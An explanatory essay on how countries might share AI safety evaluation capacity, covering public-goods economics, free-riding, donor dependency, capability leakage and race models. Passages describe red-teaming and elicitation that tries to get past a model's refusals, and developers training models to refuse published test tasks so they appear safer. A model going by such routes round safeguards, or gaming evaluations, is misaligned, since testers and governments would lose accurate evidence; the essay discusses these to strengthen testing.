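# Sharing AI safety tools and evaluation capacity with other countries

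## What does sharing AI safety capacity involve?

Sharing AI safety capacity means giving other countries the ability to test advanced AI models and judge their risks. A few countries hold most of this capacity. Their companies build the most capable models, and some of their governments run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test such models and study their risks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco with founding members from nine countries and the European Commission. A government without an institute largely has to rely on others' accounts of how these models behave, even though the same models are used in its country's banks, schools and ministries.

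Some people who propose changing this start from AI's benefits and ask how poorer countries can get a share of them. Others start from AI's dangers and argue that everyone gains from safe AI, as they do from a stable climate, and so has a stake in producing it. Testing tools don't quite fit either approach.

### Where safety tools fit in benefit sharing

International AI benefit sharing is the usual name for efforts to speed up or widen other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, describes three ways to do this.

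One option is to share the resources that go into AI development: computing power, skilled people, data, and information about how developers train their models. States could pool computing power, for instance, much as they pool resources for particle physics at CERN. Another option is to share access to finished systems through ordinary applications, an API (a channel that lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers), or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Price can limit access. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. The last option is to share money, either from company profits or through a public body that collects and redistributes it.

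None of the three headings is specifically for safety tools. Evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, is listed as one use of shared resources, alongside developing, fine-tuning and deploying models. This makes sense, since a country can use shared computing time to test a model as easily as to train one. But when Dennis and colleagues discuss what rich countries could do immediately, they name digital infrastructure and narrow applications for development goals, and do not mention testing tools. They say developing countries should have a voice on safety protocols, which would be valuable but would not give those countries a way to check whether a model follows the protocols.

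*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, the report's short summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis, includes an option closer to sharing safety capacity, which is to share defensive AI, such as systems that strengthen cybersecurity or detect new pandemics. These systems protect a country from outside threats but reveal little about the models its own citizens use.

Dennis and colleagues warn in the full report that a large gift of one resource may be worth little by itself. Advanced chips, for example, do not help a country that lacks people who can use them. Almost the same warning applies to testing.

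### One evaluation, from start to finish

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new chatbot would help an untrained person break into the control systems of its electricity grid.

Testers first have to define a risk precisely enough to test it, including what sort of attacker they have in mind and what that person could do without the chatbot. Chris Meserole, who headed the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended making this comparison at a Shanghai forum in July 2024. Concordia AI, the social enterprise that hosted the forum, recorded that he gave what someone could find by searching the web as an example of a baseline. A country without an institute can read the published research on such risks, but it probably lacks people who follow that research closely enough to know which worries are out of date.

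Next they write tasks. In one, the model might have to find a flaw in a copy of some control software, and in another, write code that exploits the flaw. Each task needs a correct answer or a marking scheme. The country's own engineers know its grid better than any foreign tester, but they may never have written a test for a language model. Borrowed tasks help only in part, because most leading models work best for English speakers, as Dennis and colleagues note, and results from an English test may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in Amharic.

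Testers need access to the model, which can range from ordinary public use to testing before release with the safeguards removed. The type of access affects what a result means. If a public chatbot refuses to help with an attack, testers learn that the safeguard held that time, but not whether the model could have helped without it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that API access is enough for developing evaluations and for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Research into a model's internal workings requires its weights, though an older model will often do. A small country can buy API access where a developer sells it, but has much less to offer in return for deeper access.

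Once testers have access to the model, they try to draw out its best performance, which specialists call elicitation. They reword the instructions, connect the model to tools, allow it many attempts and try to get past its refusals. Meserole's advice applies here too: small changes in wording can change the answers, and testers should examine the whole system under hostile as well as normal use. An inexperienced team probably does the most damage at this step, because a half-hearted attempt produces a low score, which makes the model look safe. Doing elicitation properly takes a lot of computing time and experienced engineers, and a country without an institute is likely to be short of both.

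Scoring is one of the easier parts of evaluating a model. If the task was to open a locked system, a program can check whether the system opened. Written answers need an expert to mark them, or a second model whose marks an expert checks. The software that runs thousands of attempts and logs the results is free to copy, so a country new to evaluation can catch up faster in this part of the work than in any other, provided it can find the experts.

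Somebody must then interpret the number. Whether completing three tasks in ten is alarming depends on how earlier models did, and on how people did with and without help. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, proposed early-warning thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a model may be approaching a line that no developer should cross. The group also admitted that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, in recommendations that Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints in full. A new team has no past results to compare with, and little experience of judging how far to trust a test.

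Finally, the government decides how to respond. It might keep the chatbot out of the grid companies, press the developer for a fix, or do nothing. Acting takes legal powers and, with a foreign company, some leverage. The Venice group wanted states to require independent audits, with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. A country that hosts no major developer would have trouble enforcing such a requirement alone.

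Five of the things in this story can cross a border:

- research findings, which help testers choose a risk and make sense of a score;
- software that runs the tests and records the results;
- test content, meaning the tasks and their marking schemes;
- trained staff, with computing power to work with;
- model access.

Together they are most of what a country needs to run an evaluation and understand the result. Legal authority is not on the list because no other country can supply it.

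### What kind of good each part is

How easily countries can share each part of AI safety capacity depends on two properties that economists use to classify goods. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep people from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives an international example of each combination. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good because it is both rivalrous and excludable. A satellite network is a club good because it can serve many users at once but can also exclude them. Ocean fish are a common good because boats compete for them and it is hard to keep boats out. A stable climate is neither rivalrous nor excludable, which makes it a public good, and it is a global one because its benefits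 cross every border.

Applied to the five parts, the test gives roughly this:

| Part | Does one country's use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep others out? | Nearest kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research findings | No | Only before publication | Public |
| Software | No, though upkeep takes someone's time | Only before publication | Public, nearly |
| Test content | Not at first, but it wears out as it spreads | Yes, while it stays secret | Club |
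| Trained staff and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Model access | A little: it uses computing power and support staff | Yes, unless the weights are public | Club |

Some of these entries are less clear-cut than they appear. Published software is close to a public good, but Blomquist and colleagues observe that, unlike clean air, it has to be made and maintained by people. Test content is the strangest case. Many countries can use the same task without using it up, but once the task is public, developers may train their models on it, deliberately or by accident, and a good score then proves very little. Some tasks are also dangerous to publish because they describe an attack in detail. The best test content therefore tends to stay within a group of trusted testers, and countries outside that group get tasks that exposure has made less useful.

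An engineer who spends a month helping a foreign ministry can't test models at home that month. Teaching is a better use of that time because the teacher keeps the skill, but the people trained may leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. Computing power is easier to lend, particularly through cloud services, because the lender can adjust or withdraw access at any time. However, this puts an institute at risk if it has built its work around the loan.

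A developer can give one government access to a model and refuse another, unless the model's weights are public. Any country can download a model with public weights and test it as thoroughly as its staff and computers allow.

The parts that are easiest to share are also the ones a newcomer can often get already. Drawing out a model's best performance and judging the result depend on experienced people and deep access, and publishing more software provides neither. It is reasonable to call AI safety a global public good if the term refers to the outcome, a world in which AI systems do not cause disasters, but the term describes the means of getting there much less well. Blomquist and colleagues make this distinction, noting that the benefits may reach everyone while the tools behind them stay scarce or closed.

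Another classification divides the field into three layers. The technical layer covers the safety of AI systems themselves, open testing tools and safety protocols. The knowledge layer covers scientific understanding and know-how for governing AI. The institutional layer covers governance frameworks and working practices, such as incident response procedures. Software and test content belong in the technical layer, and research findings in the knowledge layer. Staff fit less neatly, because scarce expertise appears in both the knowledge and institutional layers. Computing power is treated separately, as a resource that is both rivalrous (one party's use leaves less for others) and excludable (others can be denied access).

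None of the three descriptions includes model access, which is a serious gap for a country that wants to run its own tests. The institutional layer does include the routines that turn a finding into a decision, which the five parts leave out. Another country can copy a written procedure for handling incidents, even if it cannot copy the authority to act on them.

### Where the proposals came from

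The idea is only a few years old, and several people have worked on more than one version of it. In 2023, Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a number of universities, outlined four possible international bodies. One of them, the AI Safety Project, would bring leading researchers together on the model of CERN and give them computing power, engineers and access to models. Its safety findings would be public, while member states could own any commercially valuable inventions or get them at an affordable price, so the plan already combined a public good with a club good. Another body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would acquire or develop advanced systems for societies that the market serves badly, which amounts to benefit sharing. A third would help countries put safety standards into practice.

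In a footnote, Ho and colleagues called AI safety a public good that might therefore receive too little funding. They worried that developers might refuse to give the Safety Project adequate access to their models, and that the project might draw scarce safety researchers away from the companies where they were most useful.

In July 2024, a group of Chinese academic and government institutions released a working report on AI safety as global public goods at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the group mainly wanted countries to share knowledge and the ability to govern AI, and included reliability and fairness alongside safety. At Concordia AI's forum during the same conference, Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology said that third-party testers provide a public good because they lower the cost of safety for industry.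 This is a looser use of the term, because a tester can turn customers away.

The Venice statement followed in September. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an account from the organisers' side, lists among the participants Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, who had both co-written the paper by Ho and colleagues. The signatories wanted states to treat safety as a protected area of academic and technical cooperation, according to Tsinghua AIR, a Chinese university institute whose dean took part. They also wanted shared research on safety and on methods that states could use to check developers' test results and, later, perhaps one another's claims. Independent funds would pay for the research and eventually grow to a third of AI research and development spending. According to the summary in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a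 Global Public Good* (2024), the statement also urged states to encourage AI safety institutes. The three main recommendations do not cover how a country with no institute would staff one.

In one of the two 2025 reports, Dennis and colleagues wrote about AI's benefits and listed computing power, skills, data, model access and money as options for sharing. In the other, Blomquist and colleagues wrote about safety. This second group included Robert Trager, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Kai Jia and Jing Zhao, who both seem to have worked on the Chinese report. They declined to recommend specific policies, but asked for a careful separation between safety work that countries can pass on freely and work that would also make models more capable. For the sensitive work, they suggested trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure, but did not say who the intermediaries would be.

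## Why would anyone pay for another country's AI safety capacity?

Many countries can use the same safety research or test suite once somebody has paid for it, so each country would rather somebody else paid. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Blomquist and colleagues expect it to affect companies as well as states, because a company bears the whole cost of making its model safer while much of the benefit goes to others.

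### A test suite nobody builds

Suppose a test suite costs $12 million to build and is worth $3 million to each of ten countries. A country that built it alone would spend $12 million to gain $3 million, so none would. Together, the ten would gain $30 million, $18 million more than the cost. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $1.2 million and be $1.8 million better off.

However, a country that stays out of the deal still gets its benefit of 3 when the others publish the suite, and it pays nothing. Five of the ten countries could fund the suite at 2.4 each and still gain a little, so every government can hope that five others will do it, but the suite won't be built if too many of them wait.

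Now suppose that one of the ten has a lot more to lose from an unsafe model, so the suite is worth 15 to it. That country builds the suite alone and gains 3 overall, while the other nine gain 27 between them without contributing. The economist Mancur Olson called a group like this "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might provide some AI safety this way, for instance by setting standards that mainly serve themselves but also help others.

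Some safety software may be free because its makers wanted it anyway. But the country that pays chooses which risks to test and in which language. The other nine gain only if they can use the suite. If running it takes 4 in staff and computing time, a free suite worth 3 goes unused. The country that paid for the suite has little reason to cover that cost, since it already has the tests it wanted.

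A government can solve the problem at home through taxes. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes public institutes that would maintain tests of frontier models, much as governments maintain measurement standards, with legal protection from the companies they assess. But no government can tax the other nine countries, so funding for testing abroad has to be voluntary.

### When a rich country gains by paying

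Whether a rich country has a selfish reason to fund a poor country's AI safety capacity depends on how their efforts combine. Blomquist and colleagues describe three ways efforts can combine.

In some work, each country's efforts add to a shared total. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of developing shared standards for safety assessment, and a library of test questions in many languages would grow in much the same way. In other work, the weakest effort limits everyone's protection. A disease can spread from whichever country fails to detect it, and they see a similar need for basic safety skills and monitoring wherever people build or use AI. In a third kind of work, one success can be enough for everybody. If one team finds a better method of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, other countries can adopt it.

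Take another invented example, in which a rich country has put 9 points of effort into safety and a poor one 2. An extra point costs 1 in either place. The rich country can spend it at home or abroad:

| How efforts combine | Shared safety now | One more point at home | One more point abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| The weakest link decides | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The best shot decides | 9 | 10 | 9 |

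Suppose each point of shared safety is worth 4 to the rich country but only 0.5 to the poor one, which has more urgent uses for its money. In the weakest-link case, the poor country won't pay 1 to gain 0.5. The rich country gains nothing by spending more at home, but it gains 4 for each 1 it spends abroad. Raising the poor country from 2 to 9 would cost 7 and bring the rich country 28. In the other two cases, the rich country can do at least as well by spending at home. However, a poor country that expects this help may stop paying for its first two points.

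It's unclear how much of AI safety follows the weakest-link pattern. A dangerous new model will most likely come from a country that already has testers, and better testing in Malawi would not stop its release. The pattern better fits misuse after release, because criminals can attack foreign networks from a country that does little monitoring.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models produce more harmful content in languages with little training data. Someone in London with translation software could exploit a gap in a model's Kiswahili safeguards, so Britain has a reason to pay the people who could find that gap.

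### What donors and recipients want

Dennis and colleagues sort the reasons for sharing AI's benefits into economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitics. They were not writing about testing in particular, and some of these reasons apply to it more than others.

Economic growth seems the weakest reason to pay. A health ministry that can check a diagnostic chatbot may adopt it sooner, or avoid an expensive mistake. But only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and a donor who cares mainly about incomes would probably pay for internet connections before training evaluators. Some recipients don't think they should have to choose. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw ties safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and also asks for fair access to computing power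 and data.

Self-determination is a much better fit for sharing safety capacity. Dennis and colleagues define it as a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue outside control. They note that countries without advanced AI may struggle to regulate foreign systems that their citizens use. Testing an imported model in its own languages and settings gives a country evidence it can use to regulate that model.

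A foreign test may not be a good substitute for a local one. The international network of AI safety institutes used AI models for some of the marking in a 2025 joint exercise, and Adan and colleagues report that these judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff contributed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, risks that testers elsewhere might have treated as minor. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a permanent institute for the continent to research regional risks and build "home-grown expertise". The institute would test locally developed models, so it would need a wider remit to check imported ones.

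The geopolitical reasons appeal mainly to donors. A frontier state, meaning one that hosts developers of the most advanced models, could use aid to strengthen alliances, win customers for its companies or gain support for its preferred rules. Training a foreign ministry's evaluators in the donor's methods probably helps a little with all three. It could also help persuade countries to accept limits on AI.

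### Benefits in return for safety commitments

Dennis and colleagues suggest giving states access to AI's benefits only if they join international efforts to reduce its risks. A state that ignores a common standard may give its own industry an advantage, but under this bargain it would lose access to those benefits. They compare the idea with Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

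Cullen O'Keefe has sketched an AI version called "Chips for Peace". *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, describes it as a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread high-risk capabilities. Members would receive benefits to make up for the burden of regulation.

The nuclear comparison is limited. Atoms for Peace offered technology that many countries wanted for its own sake, and testing software is much less valuable to them. No government would give up an ambitious AI programme for a set of cybersecurity tasks. *Sharing the AI Windfall* concedes that persuading a country to make such a sacrifice may require the United States to share power, for example by giving that country a say in how it uses its most advanced models. One of the essay's more modest suggestions is to let other states add to the tests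 for frontier American models. This would require little of the United States and would give those states some influence over what counts as dangerous.

Safety capacity probably matters more for helping countries keep an agreement than for rewarding them for joining. A country can't honour a promise to test models if it has no testers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which AI safety institutes would audit the largest models and could have the development of those models paused. Institutes would probably need to accept one another's results, because each might get deep access only to models built in its own jurisdiction. They also report a proposal for regional institutes to support states that lack the expertise or money for audits.

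Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives for states to sign an agreement. They describe a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which an international body would certify states, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Rich members would then have to help poor countries qualify or accept shutting them out.

### Would the tools spread anyway?

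A programme to share safety tools would be wasted effort if the tools spread without one. Dennis and colleagues raise this possibility about AI's benefits in general. They note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model and that the price of using leading models keeps falling. The argument applies even more strongly to free testing software.

Some evaluation has also developed with little outside help. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025, including SAfriSenti, a South African project to detect sentiment in African languages. Its team had no external funding and used university hardware and some rented computing, but relying on volunteers to label data limited the project's size. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed only about 20 hours on an advanced chip for a speech recognition study, and a grant covered that time.

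Organisations that can keep going don't seem to spread by themselves. All twelve projects ran on temporary resources. One, IrokoBench, depended on five short-term sources of computing, each with its own application. None combined dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of the computing power. Hardware is not always the obstacle. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade chip, but researchers in Spain designed it and did the analysis.

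The redundancy objection is a good reason not to spend much on distributing software, but it hardly applies to salaries. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) calls short-term training unsustainable for the least developed regions and proposes long-term help and development funds instead. The report had co-leads from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, and contributors from several developing countries.

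Donors might refuse to pay for another country's AI safety capacity. Dennis and colleagues call this the problem of intractability, and the record of foreign aid supports them. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income. A small testing team costs far less than a data centre, so it is more likely to be funded than most forms of benefit sharing. But a donor would still have to pay every year for results that may be invisible if all goes well.

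### Responsibility and fairness

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could take pressure off the people who build the riskiest systems. If safety is everyone's job, a leading developer can ask why everyone else isn't doing more. Companies might also spend less on safety research if they think they'll have to give away the results.

Testing by other countries need not relieve AI developers of their duty to build safe models, just as inspecting imported cars doesn't relieve the manufacturer of its duty to build safe ones. Blomquist and colleagues note that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food began locally or nationally and later became international. They think AI rules could develop the same way while keeping the duties at each level clear. More testers would also make it harder for a developer to hide a fault. The risk is that a developer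 will present good results from a dozen countries as proof of safety. Britain's institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has said that evaluations cannot currently certify that a model is safe.

Another worry is that safety rules will hold poorer countries back. In climate negotiations, developing countries feared that limits on emissions would slow their industrialisation, and the UN climate convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which gives all countries duties, but not the same ones. In the case of AI, some people reply that safe AI will eventually make every economy much richer. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that poorer countries can rely on this, since a country with no say today could miss the early benefits and be left out of later decisions.

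The objection applies to rules more than to testing capacity. A country that can test a model isn't obliged to delay it, and its own testers may find a foreign rule unnecessary. Rules can also exempt small developers. Many of the treaties that Scholefield and colleagues review would cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, though that amount varies enormously from treaty to treaty.

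Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained its InkubaLM language model on eight A100 chips. At full speed, those chips would take about 127 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. They would reach 10<sup>21</sup>, the lowest threshold in the review, in under five days. A treaty that used the lower threshold could easily cover a company like Lelapa, but one that used the higher threshold would not.

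### Depending on the donor

The most serious objection for recipients is probably dependency. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that sharing may repeat old patterns of dependence and become another contest for influence between the United States and China. Few other countries have AI resources to offer, so a recipient has less choice than with ordinary aid. The paper also notes that in earlier benefit-sharing efforts, poorer countries provided genetic material for medical research but usually failed to get the resulting benefits, such as products for use in a pandemic.

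Dennis and colleagues describe several ways a donor could misuse its position. It could restrict trade in a technology and then offer to relax the restrictions as a favour, or wait until a country relied on its AI systems and then threaten to cut them off. A donor with no such plan might still break its promise, leaving a recipient that had counted on the support worse off than before. Well-meant safety rules can also cause lasting resentment, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has among states that gave up the right to nuclear weapons.

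Testing makes the problem worse, because a safety institute may need to criticise the donor's own companies, which is difficult if those companies supply its model access. *Sharing the AI Windfall* points out that a donor can cut off an API whenever it likes. The risk of losing access would make an institute cautious about publishing unfavourable results.

Adan and colleagues tried to measure this dependence. For each of twelve African projects, they recorded who decided what to test and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access. Where Africans led the design but others controlled the resources, independence was never more than partial. The only projects that controlled both, Sunbird and SAfriSenti, were also the only ones that scored high. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that the result follows partly from how they defined independence. They also found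 no record that Kenya had run a model in any of the international network's joint tests. The same was true of Canada, so poverty can't be the whole explanation, and either country may have chosen its role.

They propose changing the terms of the help. Participants in joint tests should get models and computing power directly, under multi-year written agreements. Each should lead at least one part of the exercise, including the scoring, and be free to publish separately and keep the tools it helped build. Donors would give up some control, so recipients may need a way to insist on these terms.

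Wiaterek and Snoeij think India might be able to demand better terms in return for access to its users, because it was already OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. Few other recipients have a market of that size. Smaller countries would probably have to bargain as a group. An African safety institute could represent its members on testing, provided that its budget didn't come from the governments and companies it was bargaining with.

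## Can safety tools be shared without spreading dangerous capabilities?

A government willing to pay for another country's testing may still worry about what it is handing over. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI's benefits could give powerful systems to people who would misuse them, and could add competitors at the frontier who might cut back on safety testing to keep up. They think the harm could outweigh the benefits, partly because nobody can recall a widely distributed system after finding a fault in it.

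They were mainly thinking of computing power and models. A test suite is much less dangerous to give away, but it can still cause capability leakage, the spread of dangerous or strategically valuable AI abilities as a side effect of sharing safety work.

### How sharing can do harm

A safety method can also make models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model both safer and better at its tasks. Sharing elicitation methods, which testers use to draw out a model's best performance, poses a similar problem. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction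 in their products. A foreign developer that learned an institute's unpublished elicitation methods might be able to improve its own model without doing the research itself.

Tests can also reveal secrets. To find out whether a model could attack a country's power grid, testers need to know where the grid is weak, and any partner working with them would learn this too. Even a test that contains no secrets may help someone who wants to build a dangerous model, because it gives them a score to improve.

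Joint work creates openings for spying and sabotage. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips may also learn about its security systems. A partner who helps write shared software could hide a backdoor in it, and if the software checks compliance with a treaty, the backdoor could let that partner cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying people to find flaws. Secrecy would therefore make the backdoor problem worse, although it helps with the other problems.

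Finally, published tests can enter a model's training data and make its scores unreliable. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the tasks in a 100-task test without having seen the answers, but it has memorised the answers to 30 of them. It gets those 30 right, plus 28 of the other 70, and scores 58 instead of 40. If the test measures a dangerous skill, the score overstates the danger. The opposite error is probably worse. A developer could train its model to refuse those particular tasks, which would make the model look safer than it is.

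### The safety-capability paradox

Blomquist and colleagues use the term "safety-capability paradox" for the difficulty of improving safety without also improving capabilities. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may help people both supervise a model and build a more powerful one.

They list some safety work that is clearly separable from capabilities:

- tools that detect harmful or discriminatory content;
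- testing protocols and evaluation frameworks for safety properties;
- incident procedures and documentation standards;
- transparency tools for auditing a system;
- shutdown mechanisms and access controls.

A second list covers work that remains tied to capabilities:

- alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend;
- evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning;
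- improvements in reliability;
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

Some evaluation tools are riskier to share than others. A fixed set of questions with known answers measures a model without changing it. Other tests need a strong AI system to play an attacker, invent new problems or mark long answers. A system that can reliably mark difficult work is also useful for training, because a developer can reward a new model for answers the system marks highly. Sharing such a system could therefore help a recipient train better models as well as test them.

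Interpretability is hard to classify as well. Blomquist and colleagues use it to illustrate the paradox, but they later name interpretability tools among the work that countries might credibly separate from capabilities. It seems more useful to classify individual tools than whole fields of research. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", or describing advances in capability as safety work, which could easily fool a donor that approves anything with "safety" in its title.

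### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues consider the hardest case, cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. One precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Americans had good reason to want Soviet weapons to be secure, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

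Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of AI safety. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, infrastructure is shared hardware and software, and evaluations are the tests themselves. For each area, they ask whether cooperation would advance the most capable AI anywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

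| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

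The paper concludes that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, but it doesn't advise against cooperating on the other two. The ratings are its authors' own judgements, and the paper did not set out to compare the benefits.

The broad categories mix items that are safe to share with riskier ones. Infrastructure, for example, includes powerful computers, which a partner could misuse, but also Inspect and Moonshot, the testing software from Britain and Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues think sharing frameworks like these probably reveals nothing sensitive. Similarly, a test for false or biased answers need not reveal as much as an evaluation of cyberattacks can.

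The ranking would also look different for a country that isn't a rival. Protocols score well because the participants write down what they already know. A new institute would learn something new from the donor, but that transfer of knowledge matters much less if the recipient has no prospect of building a frontier model.

### What institutes could tell one another

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs) should share with the international network. For each kind of information, she asks whether it might include a company's proprietary information and whether a leak might help someone build more capable models or threaten national security.

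If both answers are no, the information is a "no brainer" and the institutes should share it by default. Her examples are lessons in running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident. If either answer is yes, the information is "high trust", and the institutes should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a close ally. This group includes unreleased models, their test results, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Everything else is a "gray area", which the institutes should decide on case by case. It includes early research findings, forecasts of risk, detailed test methods, and results that an institute shares after a model's release.

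Suppose one institute has tested whether a model could help an untrained person misuse biology, and another asks for a copy of the evaluation.

The software is a no brainer, because it would work just as well for a test of arithmetic.

The scoring method consists of general rules and a marking scheme for each question. The general rules, such as how many experts mark each answer and what happens when they disagree, are evaluation standards, so the institute can share them too. But each marking scheme contains the correct answer, so it is at least as sensitive as the question.

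Thurnherr puts detailed test methods, including the tasks, in the gray area. That seems right for textbook-level test questions. But some biology test questions would help an attacker if they leaked, so they belong in the high-trust category under her own second question.

How safely evaluation results can be shared depends on timing and detail. Before the model's release, they belong in the high-trust category, partly because a developer that fears leaks may stop cooperating with the institute. After release, they move to the gray area. A one-sentence finding that the model gave little help is fairly safe to share, but a full record of where it helped most is not, because, as Thurnherr notes, leaked results can point hostile groups towards research they would not otherwise have considered promising.

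The elicitation methods are probably the most sensitive part. Thurnherr includes them in the gray area, but a proven way to get dangerous biological advice from a model is also a set of instructions for misusing that model. The institute could still teach general techniques, such as giving a model more attempts at a task.

Thurnherr wrote the framework to serve British and American interests. Under it, a new institute can get software and standards immediately, but it will still lack the skill to draw out a model's abilities and access to models before release. It will have to wait for both, perhaps indefinitely.

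### Helping a country that is behind

A leading state may also worry that its help will let a competitor catch up, and that a closer race will be more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a mathematical model to work out when this would happen.

In the model, two states race to deploy a powerful technology, and one starts with more knowledge. Each can wait and learn more, deploy a cautious version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Extra power improves a state's chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. "Enmity" measures how bad it would be for each state if the other won, though losing is always less bad than a disaster.

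If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, the lagging state waits to deploy. Helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous, because it may then have a reason to deploy early. If enmity is high and the lagging state's technology is fairly good, it is already willing to risk deploying a system it barely understands. Help can then make the race safer, because a state with more knowledge can get the same performance at less risk. If enmity is low enough, no state deploys until it is safe, and help does not change the risk.

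Some experimental evidence supports the idea that those who fall behind in a race take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. But how people play a game is only a rough guide to how governments would behave.

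Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between companies and finds that each one races harder as more join, but that complete openness slows them down. Gan's illustrative example has three companies and covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months. If they all published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would take 69 months, the same as under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they release. Sharing a few testing methods with one foreign institute would also fall far short of the complete openness in the model.

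Sharing can also be part of a deal to avoid a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) show that a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to give up a dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries. When the stakes are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

These models barely apply to most countries that want help with testing. A country with a handful of government evaluators and no frontier developer isn't in the race, and better tests won't make it a competitor. The more realistic danger is that a competitor will get the shared material from that country's government, which is a reason to protect the most sensitive methods and share the rest.

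Sharing computing power requires more caution, particularly if the recipient also develops models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidizing computing power for a developer that is only slightly more careful than its competitors does not reliably make AI safer.

### Could better safety lead to more risk-taking?

When an activity becomes safer, people may take more risks, an effect economists call risk compensation. For example, drivers with seatbelts may drive a little faster and lose some of the benefit.

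In the model by Stafford and colleagues, risk compensation can outweigh the benefit of safety research. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states avoid deploying the most powerful version if it carries a 22% chance of disaster, and their numbers imply that the race ends in disaster about 4% of the time. If safety research cuts the 22% to 16%, both states become willing to deploy it immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17%.

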